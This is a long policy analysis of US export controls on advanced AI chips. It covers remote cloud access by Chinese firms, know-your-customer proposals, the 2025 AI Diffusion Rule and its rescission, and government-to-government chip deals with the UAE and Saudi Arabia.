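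This control depended on who received the chips. Nvidia needed a license to supply a Chinese cloud company's data center in Malaysia, but not to supply a Malaysian company that rented all of an identical data center to the same Chinese company. BIS knew about this gap, and in the same document it asked cloud providers how they would recognize a customer who was developing a powerful AI model and what rules they could realistically follow.

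### Why renting was not an export

Long before anyone restricted AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had decided that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover the service of providing computing capacity. A company had asked whether the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing. The bureau answered that the regulations cover the movement of goods, software and technology, and that a company providing computing capacity ships none of these to its customer. The provider therefore does not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

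The company also asked about the results that a customer takes away. BIS said the provider was not the exporter of those results, because the customer gets the main benefit from them. The EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States, so a foreign customer could not be the exporter either, and the results ordinarily had no exporter.

As an exception, an American provider needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons.

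BIS had a way to regulate remote use even then. One license exception for computers applied only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the exported machines, in person or remotely. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. The obstacle was practical, since BIS plainly thought it could attach conditions about remote users to machines it allowed to be exported.

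*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applied the same reasoning to software. Foreign users who run a program on an American server without downloading it only exchange data with it, so no software is exported. BIS accepted this even for foreign government agencies using encryption software that BIS restricted for export to them. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called the question metaphysical, since foreign users work with the program exactly as if it were on their own hard drives.

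Little was at stake in 2009, when a typical cloud customer wanted to store data or run routine programs. After October 2022, the same reasoning applied to a chip that is valuable only for the calculations it performs, so someone who cannot buy the chip but can run calculations on it remotely loses little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the main argument for controlling the cloud is that it is inconsistent to restrict sales of a chip while letting the same people use it remotely.

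### What a shipment ban costs a lab that can rent

A simple example shows how much the gap matters. All the numbers in it are invented.

A Chinese lab wants 10 million hours of H100 time. If it could install H100s at home, each hour would cost $2.00. Renting H100s in Malaysia costs $2.20 an hour. If the lab can do neither, it has to use weaker Chinese chips, which cost $5.00 to do the computing that an H100 does in an hour.

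| Route | Cost per H100-hour (invented) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at home | $2.00 | $20 million |
| H100s rented abroad | $2.20 | $22 million |
| Chinese chips at home | $5.00 | $50 million |

The United States now bans shipments of H100s to China but leaves renting legal. The lab rents instead, so the ban costs it $2 million, or 10 percent. If the lab could not rent, the ban would cost it $30 million. In general, a ban costs the lab the difference in price between the route it has lost and the cheapest one it has left. Stricter customs checks would not raise the $2 million, because the lab isn't importing anything.

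Renting has drawbacks besides the price. The lab has to send its data abroad, and the United States could cut off its access in the middle of a project. If the lab would pay 30 cents an hour to avoid these problems, the ban costs it $5 million once they are included.

A shortage of chips to rent would hurt the lab much more. If it can find only 4 million hours abroad, it pays an extra $0.8 million for those hours and an extra $18 million to do the rest of the work on Chinese chips. So the effect of a shipment ban depends mostly on how much foreign capacity Chinese customers can rent, and none of the 2022 and 2023 rules limited that.

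### Early evidence of Chinese renters

In March 2023, the Financial Times reported an early case involving iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company that the United States had blacklisted in 2019. Two iFlytek employees said the company was renting access to A100s, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. ForkLog's *Media*, another summary of the report, adds that the employees found renting expensive but workable, and that using rented chips for a long time was much like owning them. This matches the example above, though the evidence comes from two unnamed people.

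The report also did not establish where the chips were. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out that the report gave no evidence of a cloud provider outside China. Chinese data centers still had A100s that they had bought before October 2022. If iFlytek was renting those, new rules for foreign clouds would not have affected the company.

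Reuters published broader evidence in August 2024. Its reporters searched China's public databases of tenders, which are purchasing notices from public institutions, and reviewed more than 50 documents from the previous year. They found at least 11 Chinese entities, most of them linked to the state, that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Providing such access did not violate US regulations, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which carries the story.

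Several of the 11 wanted AI models such as Anthropic's Claude or general computing power. The other seven asked for restricted Nvidia chips, as Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud for access* shows:

| Buyer | What it sought | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | A company in Hefei won the contract; cloud provider unknown |
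| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Contract awarded; planned to spend almost 500,000 yuan |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | Paid 196,000 yuan |
| Shenzhen University | A100s and H100s through an Amazon account | Paid 200,000 yuan |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Amazon account with access to A100 clusters | Paid 85,000 yuan; Amazon says the college used no restricted chips |
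| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three years of access to A100s | Contract awarded |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers | Purchase unconfirmed |

Most of these purchases were very small. The Southern University of Science and Technology paid the equivalent of about $1.17 per chip-hour, if its server was available around the clock. At that price, Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) would rent fewer than three A100s for a year, far too few to train a leading model.

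In May 2024, two months after USTC's tender for 4,000 A100s, the Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations. It cited the university's work on quantum computing that could help the Chinese military and its involvement in China's nuclear program. But the Entity List restricts deliveries of goods, software and technology, so the listing did not by itself stop the university from renting chips.

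The tenders are good evidence that Chinese institutions regarded renting as a normal way to get these chips, since they advertised for it publicly. It is hard to tell from them how much renting took place, because a tender may not lead to a contract and most of the documents don't make clear where the chips are. Private companies, which signed the much larger contracts that became known in 2025 and 2026, have no duty to publish what they rent.

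The documents also show that all four entities that named Amazon as their cloud got their access from Chinese intermediaries rather than from Amazon, which makes it harder to check customers. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws, which was probably true. After Reuters contacted it, the company edited dozens of Chinese-language posts to note that some services were unavailable in its China regions, and deleted several promotional posts.

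### A ban, or customer checks?

A House bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned anyone in China or Macau from using restricted chips remotely. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would instead give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

CSET and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had examined what BIS could do without a new law. They concluded that its only option was to regulate "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone in the United States. BIS can forbid such people to support certain activities even if no goods change hands. The two think tanks considered two versions:

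- BIS could stop US persons from giving any user in China access to advanced chips.
- It could stop them from providing any cloud service, with advanced chips or without, to Chinese military, security and intelligence users.

CSET advised against the broad version. Foreign cloud providers could escape it by taking Americans off their China sales teams, and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies do not count as US persons. If a French company rents out chips in Indonesia and no American takes part in the sale, the United States has no authority over the rental. No other country has equivalent controls. The narrow version has the same weaknesses, and CSET also considered it nearly impossible to be confident that any given Chinese company was purely commercial.

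Both versions also penalize a provider only if it knows who its customer is, and in 2023 no rule required providers to find out. CSET and CNAS therefore expected either version to be ineffective without know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

They were too pessimistic about the legal options. In November 2026, BIS made the license for the chips themselves depend on whom a data center would serve, so the requirement covers the French company in Indonesia even if it employs no Americans. This resembles the old condition about Cubans and Iranians using exported computers.

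Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made KYC checks the center of their proposal. They modeled it on banking, where banks have to verify who their clients are. The scheme had four parts:

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer runs. Providers already record chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations.
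2. Providers verify customers above the threshold, keep records, watch for fraud and report customers who match a high-risk profile.
3. The Commerce Department hires enough experts to run the scheme.
4. The United States persuades other countries to adopt similar rules.

Egan and Heim opposed a general ban because they thought it would cost American cloud providers business and push Chinese developers toward domestic chips or non-American providers. They also saw an advantage in renting chips, because a cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time. Once a chip has reached China, the US government cannot see how it is used or take it back, and its owner can combine it with others.

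This is a good argument for preferring chip rentals to chip exports, but a weaker one for allowing rentals at all. Cutting off a customer stops its next training run, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded. The provider also has to know who the customer is, and it may not if a reseller opened the account.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a reply to BIS's question about cloud providers, supported an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run, a figure from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. A scheme with that threshold would have missed every purchase that Reuters found. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for training, about 32,000 H100s would take three months to do that many operations, and USTC's 4,000 A100s would take more than six years.

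Heim and Egan had anticipated part of this problem. They wanted providers to report to the government every six months how much compute each region was renting, which would reveal a surge of small contracts. To detect customers who split a large job among several clouds to stay under the threshold, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets providers identify shared customers without showing one another their full lists. For export controls, they would have barred only organizations on the Entity List from renting above the threshold, at least at first.

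CSET told BIS that the case for new rules also depended on how much Chinese organizations were using foreign clouds. Nobody had a good estimate of that use in late 2023.

### The customer-identification proposal and approved data centers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The commerce secretary could also have barred particular customers. Biden's order had told the department to use emergency economic powers instead of export law, so the 2009 opinion was no obstacle.

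The department had not finished the rule by August 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reporting duty for AI training, but the identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021. The proposal applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian cloud that owned its own H100s would not have had to check its customers' identities.

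The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did complete one measure aimed at foreign data centers. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which took effect that October, opened the validated end user (VEU) program to data centers. The government would examine an applicant's security and other safeguards. An approved operator could move its chips only between its own approved sites and needed separate permission to send them to anyone else abroad.

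The older VEU program covered companies in India and China. The data center version was open to companies in countries where AI chips required a license, except countries under an arms embargo. A company in the Emirates that wanted thousands of chips could go through one thorough review instead of a long series of applications, which gave BIS a way to reward good behavior. The program gave no such incentive to a data center in Malaysia, which could already buy the same chips without a license and rent them to whomever it liked.

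## The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to ship an advanced AI chip to any country, including Britain and Japan, but exempted most shipments, subject to detailed conditions. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

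The earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from China. With this rule, BIS also sought to regulate large clusters in countries friendly to the United States, reasoning that any cluster abroad carries some risk of theft or diversion. BIS also considered American leadership in AI a security interest in itself, so the rule had a commercial side from the start.

### Three groups of countries

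The rule placed 18 allies in a favored group with the United States. Ten were members of the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS still presumed it would refuse license applications for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The remaining countries, about 140 including Switzerland and Malaysia, formed a middle group.

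A company in an allied country could import any number of AI chips without a license if its ultimate parent was also based in an allied country or the United States. In the SemiAnalysis report *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) give the example of Volvo, the Swedish car maker, which would have counted as Chinese because China's Geely owns most of it. The rule did not treat Poland as an allied country, so a Polish cloud company could not have used the exception either, even for a data center in Germany.

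The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the favored group, or rent them to such companies for training the largest AI models. If the buyer's chips added up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS before the first shipment.

### Small orders and country allocations

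A company in the middle group could buy AI chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without a license, which is 1,699 H100s or 747 B200s. It had to certify that it was still under the limit and buy the chips directly, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors. The seller had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s. All subsidiaries of one parent company shared a single limit.

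For larger orders, the company could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would presumptively approve applications until the chips licensed for that country reached a total TPP of 790 million, and refuse them after that. All license applicants in the country shared this allocation, which covered 2025 through 2027 and was enough for about 49,900 H100s or 21,900 B200s. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cluster of about 13,000 B300s, costing on the order of $1 billion, could use up the whole allocation.

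BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licenses to one year so that companies would not reserve capacity they did not need. It could double a country's allocation if that country's government promised to protect the chips.

Small orders did not count against the allocation. Thirty unrelated companies each buying up to the limit could have imported more in one year than all of a country's licensed buyers could in three. Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to exploit this with shell companies, as Huawei had done to obtain other restricted technology. The certificates and notices would at least have left records, which Malaysia's license-free trade did not.

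The same provisions tightened controls in some countries and loosened them in others. Malaysian and Singaporean companies, which could previously import unlimited H100s, now faced limits. Companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had needed a license for every data center chip since 2023, could now buy up to 1,699 H100s a year without one.

### Universal and national VEU status

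Companies with bigger plans needed validated end user (VEU) status. BIS split the data center VEU program it had created in October 2024 into universal and national versions.

Universal status was open to companies whose ultimate parent was based in the United States or an allied country. One authorization let them build data centers anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, as long as they notified BIS 180 days before the first shipment to each new site. BIS set three limits on where they could put their compute:

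- No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and the allied countries.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one middle-group country.
- An American company could have no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The percentages applied to the combined TPP of all the controlled AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. The 25 percent limit is often summarized as a requirement that a company keep 75 percent of its compute in allied countries, counting the United States as one of them. The 50 percent limit did not apply to French or Japanese companies.

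National status was also open to companies from the middle group, but each authorization covered only one country, so a company that wanted to build in both Kenya and the Emirates needed two. Each company's limit in each country was set to rise from a TPP of 633 million in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose these figures to keep each company's cluster about a year behind what BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Chips for universal or national VEUs did not count against the country's own allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

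The owner of the chips had to apply for validated end user (VEU) status. If another company operated the chips, it needed VEU status too, as the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains. This would have complicated the common arrangement in which a financing company owns the chips and a neocloud runs them.

Both kinds of VEU had to report the chips at each facility to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years and allow inspections. They had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from their supply chains, and disclose Chinese investors and lenders. They had to vet everyone with unescorted access to a data center, and their server rooms could not have windows. An outside assessor had to certify each year that their security was consistent with FedRAMP High, the standard the US government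 uses for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

National VEUs, unlike universal VEUs, had to give BIS a list of their customers. They also had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server.

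The rule was also unclear about whether an applicant for national status needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States. One passage made this a condition, while another said only that BIS might seek assurances. Under the stricter reading, a well-run company could be turned down because its government had no such arrangement.

### How many chips could go to Malaysia

Suppose an American hyperscaler owns AI chips equivalent to 1 million H100s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion. As a universal VEU, it could put 7 percent of them, or 70,000, in Malaysia. The table compares this with what a Malaysian company could import.

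| Buyer and route | H100s | Or B200s |
|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler with universal VEU status | 70,000 | 30,800 |
| Malaysian company, small orders, per year | 1,699 | 747 |
| All licensed buyers in Malaysia together, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| The same, if BIS doubled Malaysia's allocation | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Malaysian company with national VEU status, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
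| Malaysian company with national VEU status, 2027 | 320,000 | 140,700 |

The hyperscaler could install about 40 times as many chips in a year as the Malaysian company could import without a license or VEU status. A license would let the company import more, but it would have to share the country's limit of 49,900 H100s with every other applicant there.

National VEU status would reverse the comparison, because the Malaysian company could then have 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 to the hyperscaler's 70,000. The hyperscaler would have to own about 1.4 million H100s for its 7 percent to match that, and about 4.6 million to match the 2027 limit. Google probably would have been large enough, because with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, it could have placed 350,000 in Malaysia.

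The hyperscaler could also raise its own limit, because for every 93 chips it added in the United States, it could install 7 more in Malaysia. The Malaysian company's limit followed a fixed schedule, regardless of how many chips it owned elsewhere.

If the hyperscaler reached the 7 percent limit in each of Malaysia, India and Brazil, it could place only 4 percent of its compute in the rest of the middle group. The 25 percent limit would therefore matter mainly to a company with very large projects in several middle-group countries.

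### What cloud providers could rent out

BIS did not make renting out chips an export. Instead, it tried to control the most powerful models that customers could train on them.

The rule added model weights to the list of controlled items. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines. Exporting the weights of an unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations required a license, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to recipients from outside the favored group. The requirement also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. Models no more capable than the best published model were exempt.

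In its 2009 opinion, BIS had decided that the results a customer takes from a cloud service ordinarily have no exporter. The new rule made one kind of result, the weights of certain AI models, an export. BIS also warned American cloud providers that they could be aiding a violation if they trained such a model for the American subsidiary of a company from outside the favored group of countries. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad.

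The rule also directly barred VEUs from training such a model in a middle-group country, and from renting chips to a company based outside the favored group to train one. VEUs could not let military or intelligence bodies from embargoed countries use their chips. But they could rent chips to other foreign customers, including Chinese ones, to run finished models or do smaller training runs.

Many training runs were below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released a few weeks earlier, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded after the rule came out, Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, said that Chinese users could still remotely use chips in countries like Malaysia and that the rule did not cover this. He and Janet Egan had earlier proposed the customer checks for cloud providers. His remark is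 slightly too strong, given the ban on the largest training runs, but it is right about nearly all other remote use.

Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate. They believed the United States wanted Chinese companies to depend on American clouds because it could then cut off their access. Egan and Heim had made the same argument for renting out chips rather than exporting them.

BIS exempted published models because anyone could already copy them, but a model cannot be published until it has been trained. If a Chinese developer that usually publishes its models, such as DeepSeek, had asked to rent chips for a very large training run, it is unclear how the provider should have treated a promise to publish the resulting model.

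Patel and colleagues also argued that the rule effectively outlawed confidential computing, because clouds would have to know what their larger customers were doing. This is probably an overstatement. A provider could use billing records to clear almost all its customers without looking at their programs. But for the few who had rented enough chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, it would have to determine whether they were training models, which the rule limited, or running finished ones, which it did not.

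### The objections and their replies

GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far?* notes that Nvidia criticized the rule well before Microsoft did. Nvidia warned that the controls would affect ordinary gaming hardware. Heim responded on ChinaTalk that the new limits applied only to data center chips and that gamers in India or Saudi Arabia would not notice a change. The rule's text supports him, because BIS widened an existing exception so that companies could ship gaming cards to the whole middle group of countries without a license or notice.

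Nvidia's commercial argument was stronger. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, told ChinaTalk that Nvidia could not redirect every chip to America or Europe because they lacked enough finished data centers. SemiAnalysis also doubted that Western demand would replace the lost sales, since H100 rental prices were falling at the time. The later shortage suggests the firm was too pessimistic about demand, although data center space remained a limit.

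Nvidia also had reason to worry about who its remaining customers would be. It had been financing neoclouds and courting governments that wanted national AI data centers, but the rule would have directed more of its foreign sales to hyperscalers, some of which design competing chips.

Oracle campaigned hardest against the rule. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck published three attacks on it, two of them before BIS released it. He objected to the lack of consultation, since BIS had issued an interim final rule, which takes effect without prior public comment. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) asked why Israel was in the same group as Yemen and why the number of allies had fallen from 20 to 18 since a leaked draft.

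Two of his more specific claims are worth checking against the text:

- Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the limits shrank 143 countries to three and a half. That is true only of a company that puts the maximum in each country it enters. The same company could put 1 percent of its compute in each of 25 countries, and its competitors could choose others.
- He wrote that no data center outside American jurisdiction could meet FedRAMP High, because one of its controls requires an American location. The rule asked for security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, and it existed to authorize foreign data centers, so BIS can hardly have meant to require that control. But it should have said so.

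Glueck's criticism of the percentages is harder to answer. He argued that if a cluster in Malaysia is dangerous, adding chips for video games in Virginia does not make it safer. BIS could reply that the percentages protected a different interest, American leadership, by keeping most compute in the United States, but it would then be conceding that part of the rule was industrial policy.

Oracle also had more to lose than its rivals. According to Patel and colleagues, its planned data centers in Malaysia were far above the 7 percent limit. Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as one of Oracle's top customers and thought some of the Malaysian capacity was probably for ByteDance. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, consult the industry and write a narrower one for high-risk uses and very large clusters.

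Microsoft waited until February 27 to object. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that customers in the middle group worried about getting enough American technology, and that the rule would become a gift to China's AI industry. The National (2025) reported that Smith compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers had expanded quickly a decade earlier.

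According to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy*, Smith wanted the administration to remove the division between allies and the middle group but keep the rule's main security provisions. This position closely fit Microsoft's interests. The company was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so it could easily stay within the 50 percent limit, and it already had the staff to meet strict security standards. But SemiAnalysis calculated that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would take it right up to the 7 percent limit.

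Governments in the middle group had different reasons to object. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, and EU commissioners said on the day of the announcement that they were concerned about restrictions on the others. Their concern was partly economic, because the EU is a single market and the rule would have made Germany a better place than Poland to start a cloud company. The rule also ranked Switzerland, India, Singapore and Israel below countries they regarded as their peers.

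The Gulf states wanted to become centers of AI computing, and they had the money and energy to do it. The rule would have made small orders easier for them, but its limits threatened their largest projects. Halligan wrote in *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf* (2025) that they might turn to China instead. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025), Smith said Beijing was already using the rule to argue that countries could not rely on the United States.

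The warning about China was the only argument that nearly all the critics shared. It assumes that Chinese companies had good AI chips to spare, which was doubtful in early 2025. They were renting Nvidia chips abroad because they could not get enough at home, and SemiAnalysis dismissed the argument as incorrect. The argument is stronger over a longer period. Glueck pointed out that foreign orders would help pay for the growth of China's chip makers, which Beijing would otherwise have to subsidize. Three years of fixed allocations would also have given those chip makers time to improve and dissatisfied customers to approach.

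The rule's defenders did not deny that it would be a burden. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said on ChinaTalk that BIS had too few people to search for diverted chips without a system that recorded where the legitimate ones were. He also said BIS had earlier asked the industry for alternatives, such as controls built into the chips, and got a lukewarm response. Heim argued that the rule could even reduce paperwork. Microsoft had needed a license for each shipment to the Emirates, and universal status would replace those licenses with one authorization.

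Goodrich compared the companies' complaints to car makers' early opposition to seat belts. He suggested looking at what the companies told shareholders, because companies had publicly called earlier rules catastrophic and then told investors the effect would be small. This is a sensible test, since American law punishes companies for misleading investors but not for exaggerating in a blog post.

The rule had supporters in the industry too. Anthropic sent the Commerce Department recommendations for strengthening it, according to a summary of the company's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and rents most of its chips from American companies, so it had a commercial reason for its position, as Oracle did for its own.

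### Whether the rule favored hyperscalers

SemiAnalysis called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, meaning that it served the companies it was supposed to restrain. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), written by an Oracle executive, went further and said that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting American hyperscalers from foreign competition. This is weak evidence of their motives, because Glueck opposes the rule and is reporting what other people said. The text of the rule is better evidence of its likely effects.

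A hyperscaler would have had large advantages over a local cloud company in a middle-group country. It needed one authorization for the whole world, while the local company needed one for each country. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal authorization within 30 days but set no such target for national ones. The hyperscaler did not have to hand over its customer list or depend on an agreement between governments. It already had lawyers and security staff who knew FedRAMP. Goodrich doubted that a small cloud company in Nepal could get through the process, though he asked whether such a company should be building an AI data center at all.

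The limits on chip quantities were less one-sided. A local company with national VEU status could install more chips in its own country than most hyperscalers could. Small clouds from allied countries also had options. An American neocloud with 30,000 H100s could install only 2,100 in Malaysia under universal status, barely more than the small-order exception allowed, but it could apply for national status there instead and get the same limit as a Malaysian company. SemiAnalysis expected the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and the Emirati company G42, to be unaffected.

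Not every hyperscaler would have gained, and SemiAnalysis expected Oracle to lose the most. The companies in the best position owned many chips, had most of them in the United States and could afford the security requirements. Google and Amazon fit that description best, as did Microsoft outside Malaysia. It is therefore roughly right to say that the rule favored hyperscalers over new cloud companies in Malaysia or Brazil, but wrong to say that it favored them over CoreWeave.

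Favoring hyperscalers would also have changed who owned chips more than who used them. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that Brunei would have to buy cloud services from Amazon instead of building its own national AI cloud. Businesses in Brunei could still have rented compute, but an American company would have set the price and decided who got an account and which government's orders to follow. This would have left BIS with fewer companies to supervise, but given Brunei's government a good reason to object.

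### The decision not to enforce it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its export enforcement officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Repealing the rule would still take a separate formal step.

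The stated reasons closely matched the arguments of Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft, but it is hard to tell how much their lobbying mattered. The new administration was undoing many of its predecessor's AI policies anyway. It also had other plans for chips, and promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that new restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade negotiations. A published allocation that applied equally to every country in the middle group would have left the United States less to negotiate over.

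Nobody can know whether the rule would have reduced Chinese developers' access to compute. SemiAnalysis's estimates of who would win and lose, and Oracle's prediction that customers would turn to China, describe a market that never existed. The estimates are still useful for judging the rule's design, because the 7 percent limit would have affected Oracle's Malaysian plans whatever happened elsewhere. But they depend on BIS processing applications on time, catching shell companies and checking reported chip counts, which it never had to do under the rule.

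The rule may have influenced behavior in the four months when companies expected it to apply. A Malaysian buyer had a strong reason to import chips before May 15, while it still needed no license, and a cloud company planning a data center there had an equally strong reason to wait. Malaysia was also in a building boom, and Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction there. A rise in its imports or a delayed project would therefore not prove that the rule was responsible.

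In practice, the May announcement restored the October 2023 rules. A Malaysian cloud company could again buy as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it and rent them to Chinese customers. A company in the Emirates again needed a license for every shipment of data center chips, so its government had a strong interest in making a deal with Washington.

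## Licenses as bargains between governments and firms, May 2025 to mid-2026

Two days after the Commerce Department gave up the AI Diffusion Rule, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates attended a ceremony in Abu Dhabi for a new AI campus. The campus was planned to reach 5 gigawatts, which would make it the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, would lead the project with American partners.

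The two governments negotiated how many chips the campus could have; no published rule set the number. BIS then licensed particular companies to receive particular shipments, using the license requirement that had covered the Gulf since 2023. Bargains like this replaced the worldwide caps.

### What the Gulf states were promised

Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 20 percent of them, or 100,000, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats that strongly opposes the deal. American companies would use the rest in their own Emirati data centers. Five years of imports at that rate would total 2.5 million chips, which would need about 5 gigawatts if they used as much power per chip as OpenAI's data center in Texas. That matches the planned size of the campus.

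In return, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, as Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, so it is hard to separate the agreement between governments from the deal with a customer.

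The licenses came slowly. Months after the May visit, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had still issued none, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. Microsoft got the first in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that in October BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American customers. None of those were for G42 (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). G42 waited until November 19, when the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for it and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

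Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its license covered about 6 percent of the planned purchase. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain during the same visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince. Almost a year later, in October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller program of around 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of the year.

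| Buyer | Promised or planned | Licensed by the end of 2025 | Progress reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies in the Emirates | About 400,000 chips a year | Several billion dollars' worth | Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in place |
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 | First 200 megawatts of the campus due in 2026 |
| Humain | 600,000 chips | Up to 35,000 | About 27,000 chips to be installed from late 2026 |

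Microsoft's figures are the clearest evidence of chips that arrived, but they are easy to misread because they are given in A100 equivalents. Microsoft reported that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. The September 2025 licenses covered the equivalent of 60,400 more, as GB300s. By total processing performance (TPP), one chip in a GB300 rack equals about 12 A100s. If Microsoft used that conversion, the new licenses covered about 5,000 GB300 chips, a seventh of the number G42 was allowed two months later.

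The plans changed after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Four people familiar with the Abu Dhabi project told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centers spread around the country, and that officials were considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

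The Emirates had been attractive because companies can build there quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the country first of ten for the value of a new AI data center. In their model, a prolonged war that delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs would drop it to sixth. They call these estimates highly uncertain. A license limits how many chips a company may import, but in 2026 missiles and construction schedules probably limited Gulf deployments as much as BIS did.

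### Who operates the chips, and on what conditions

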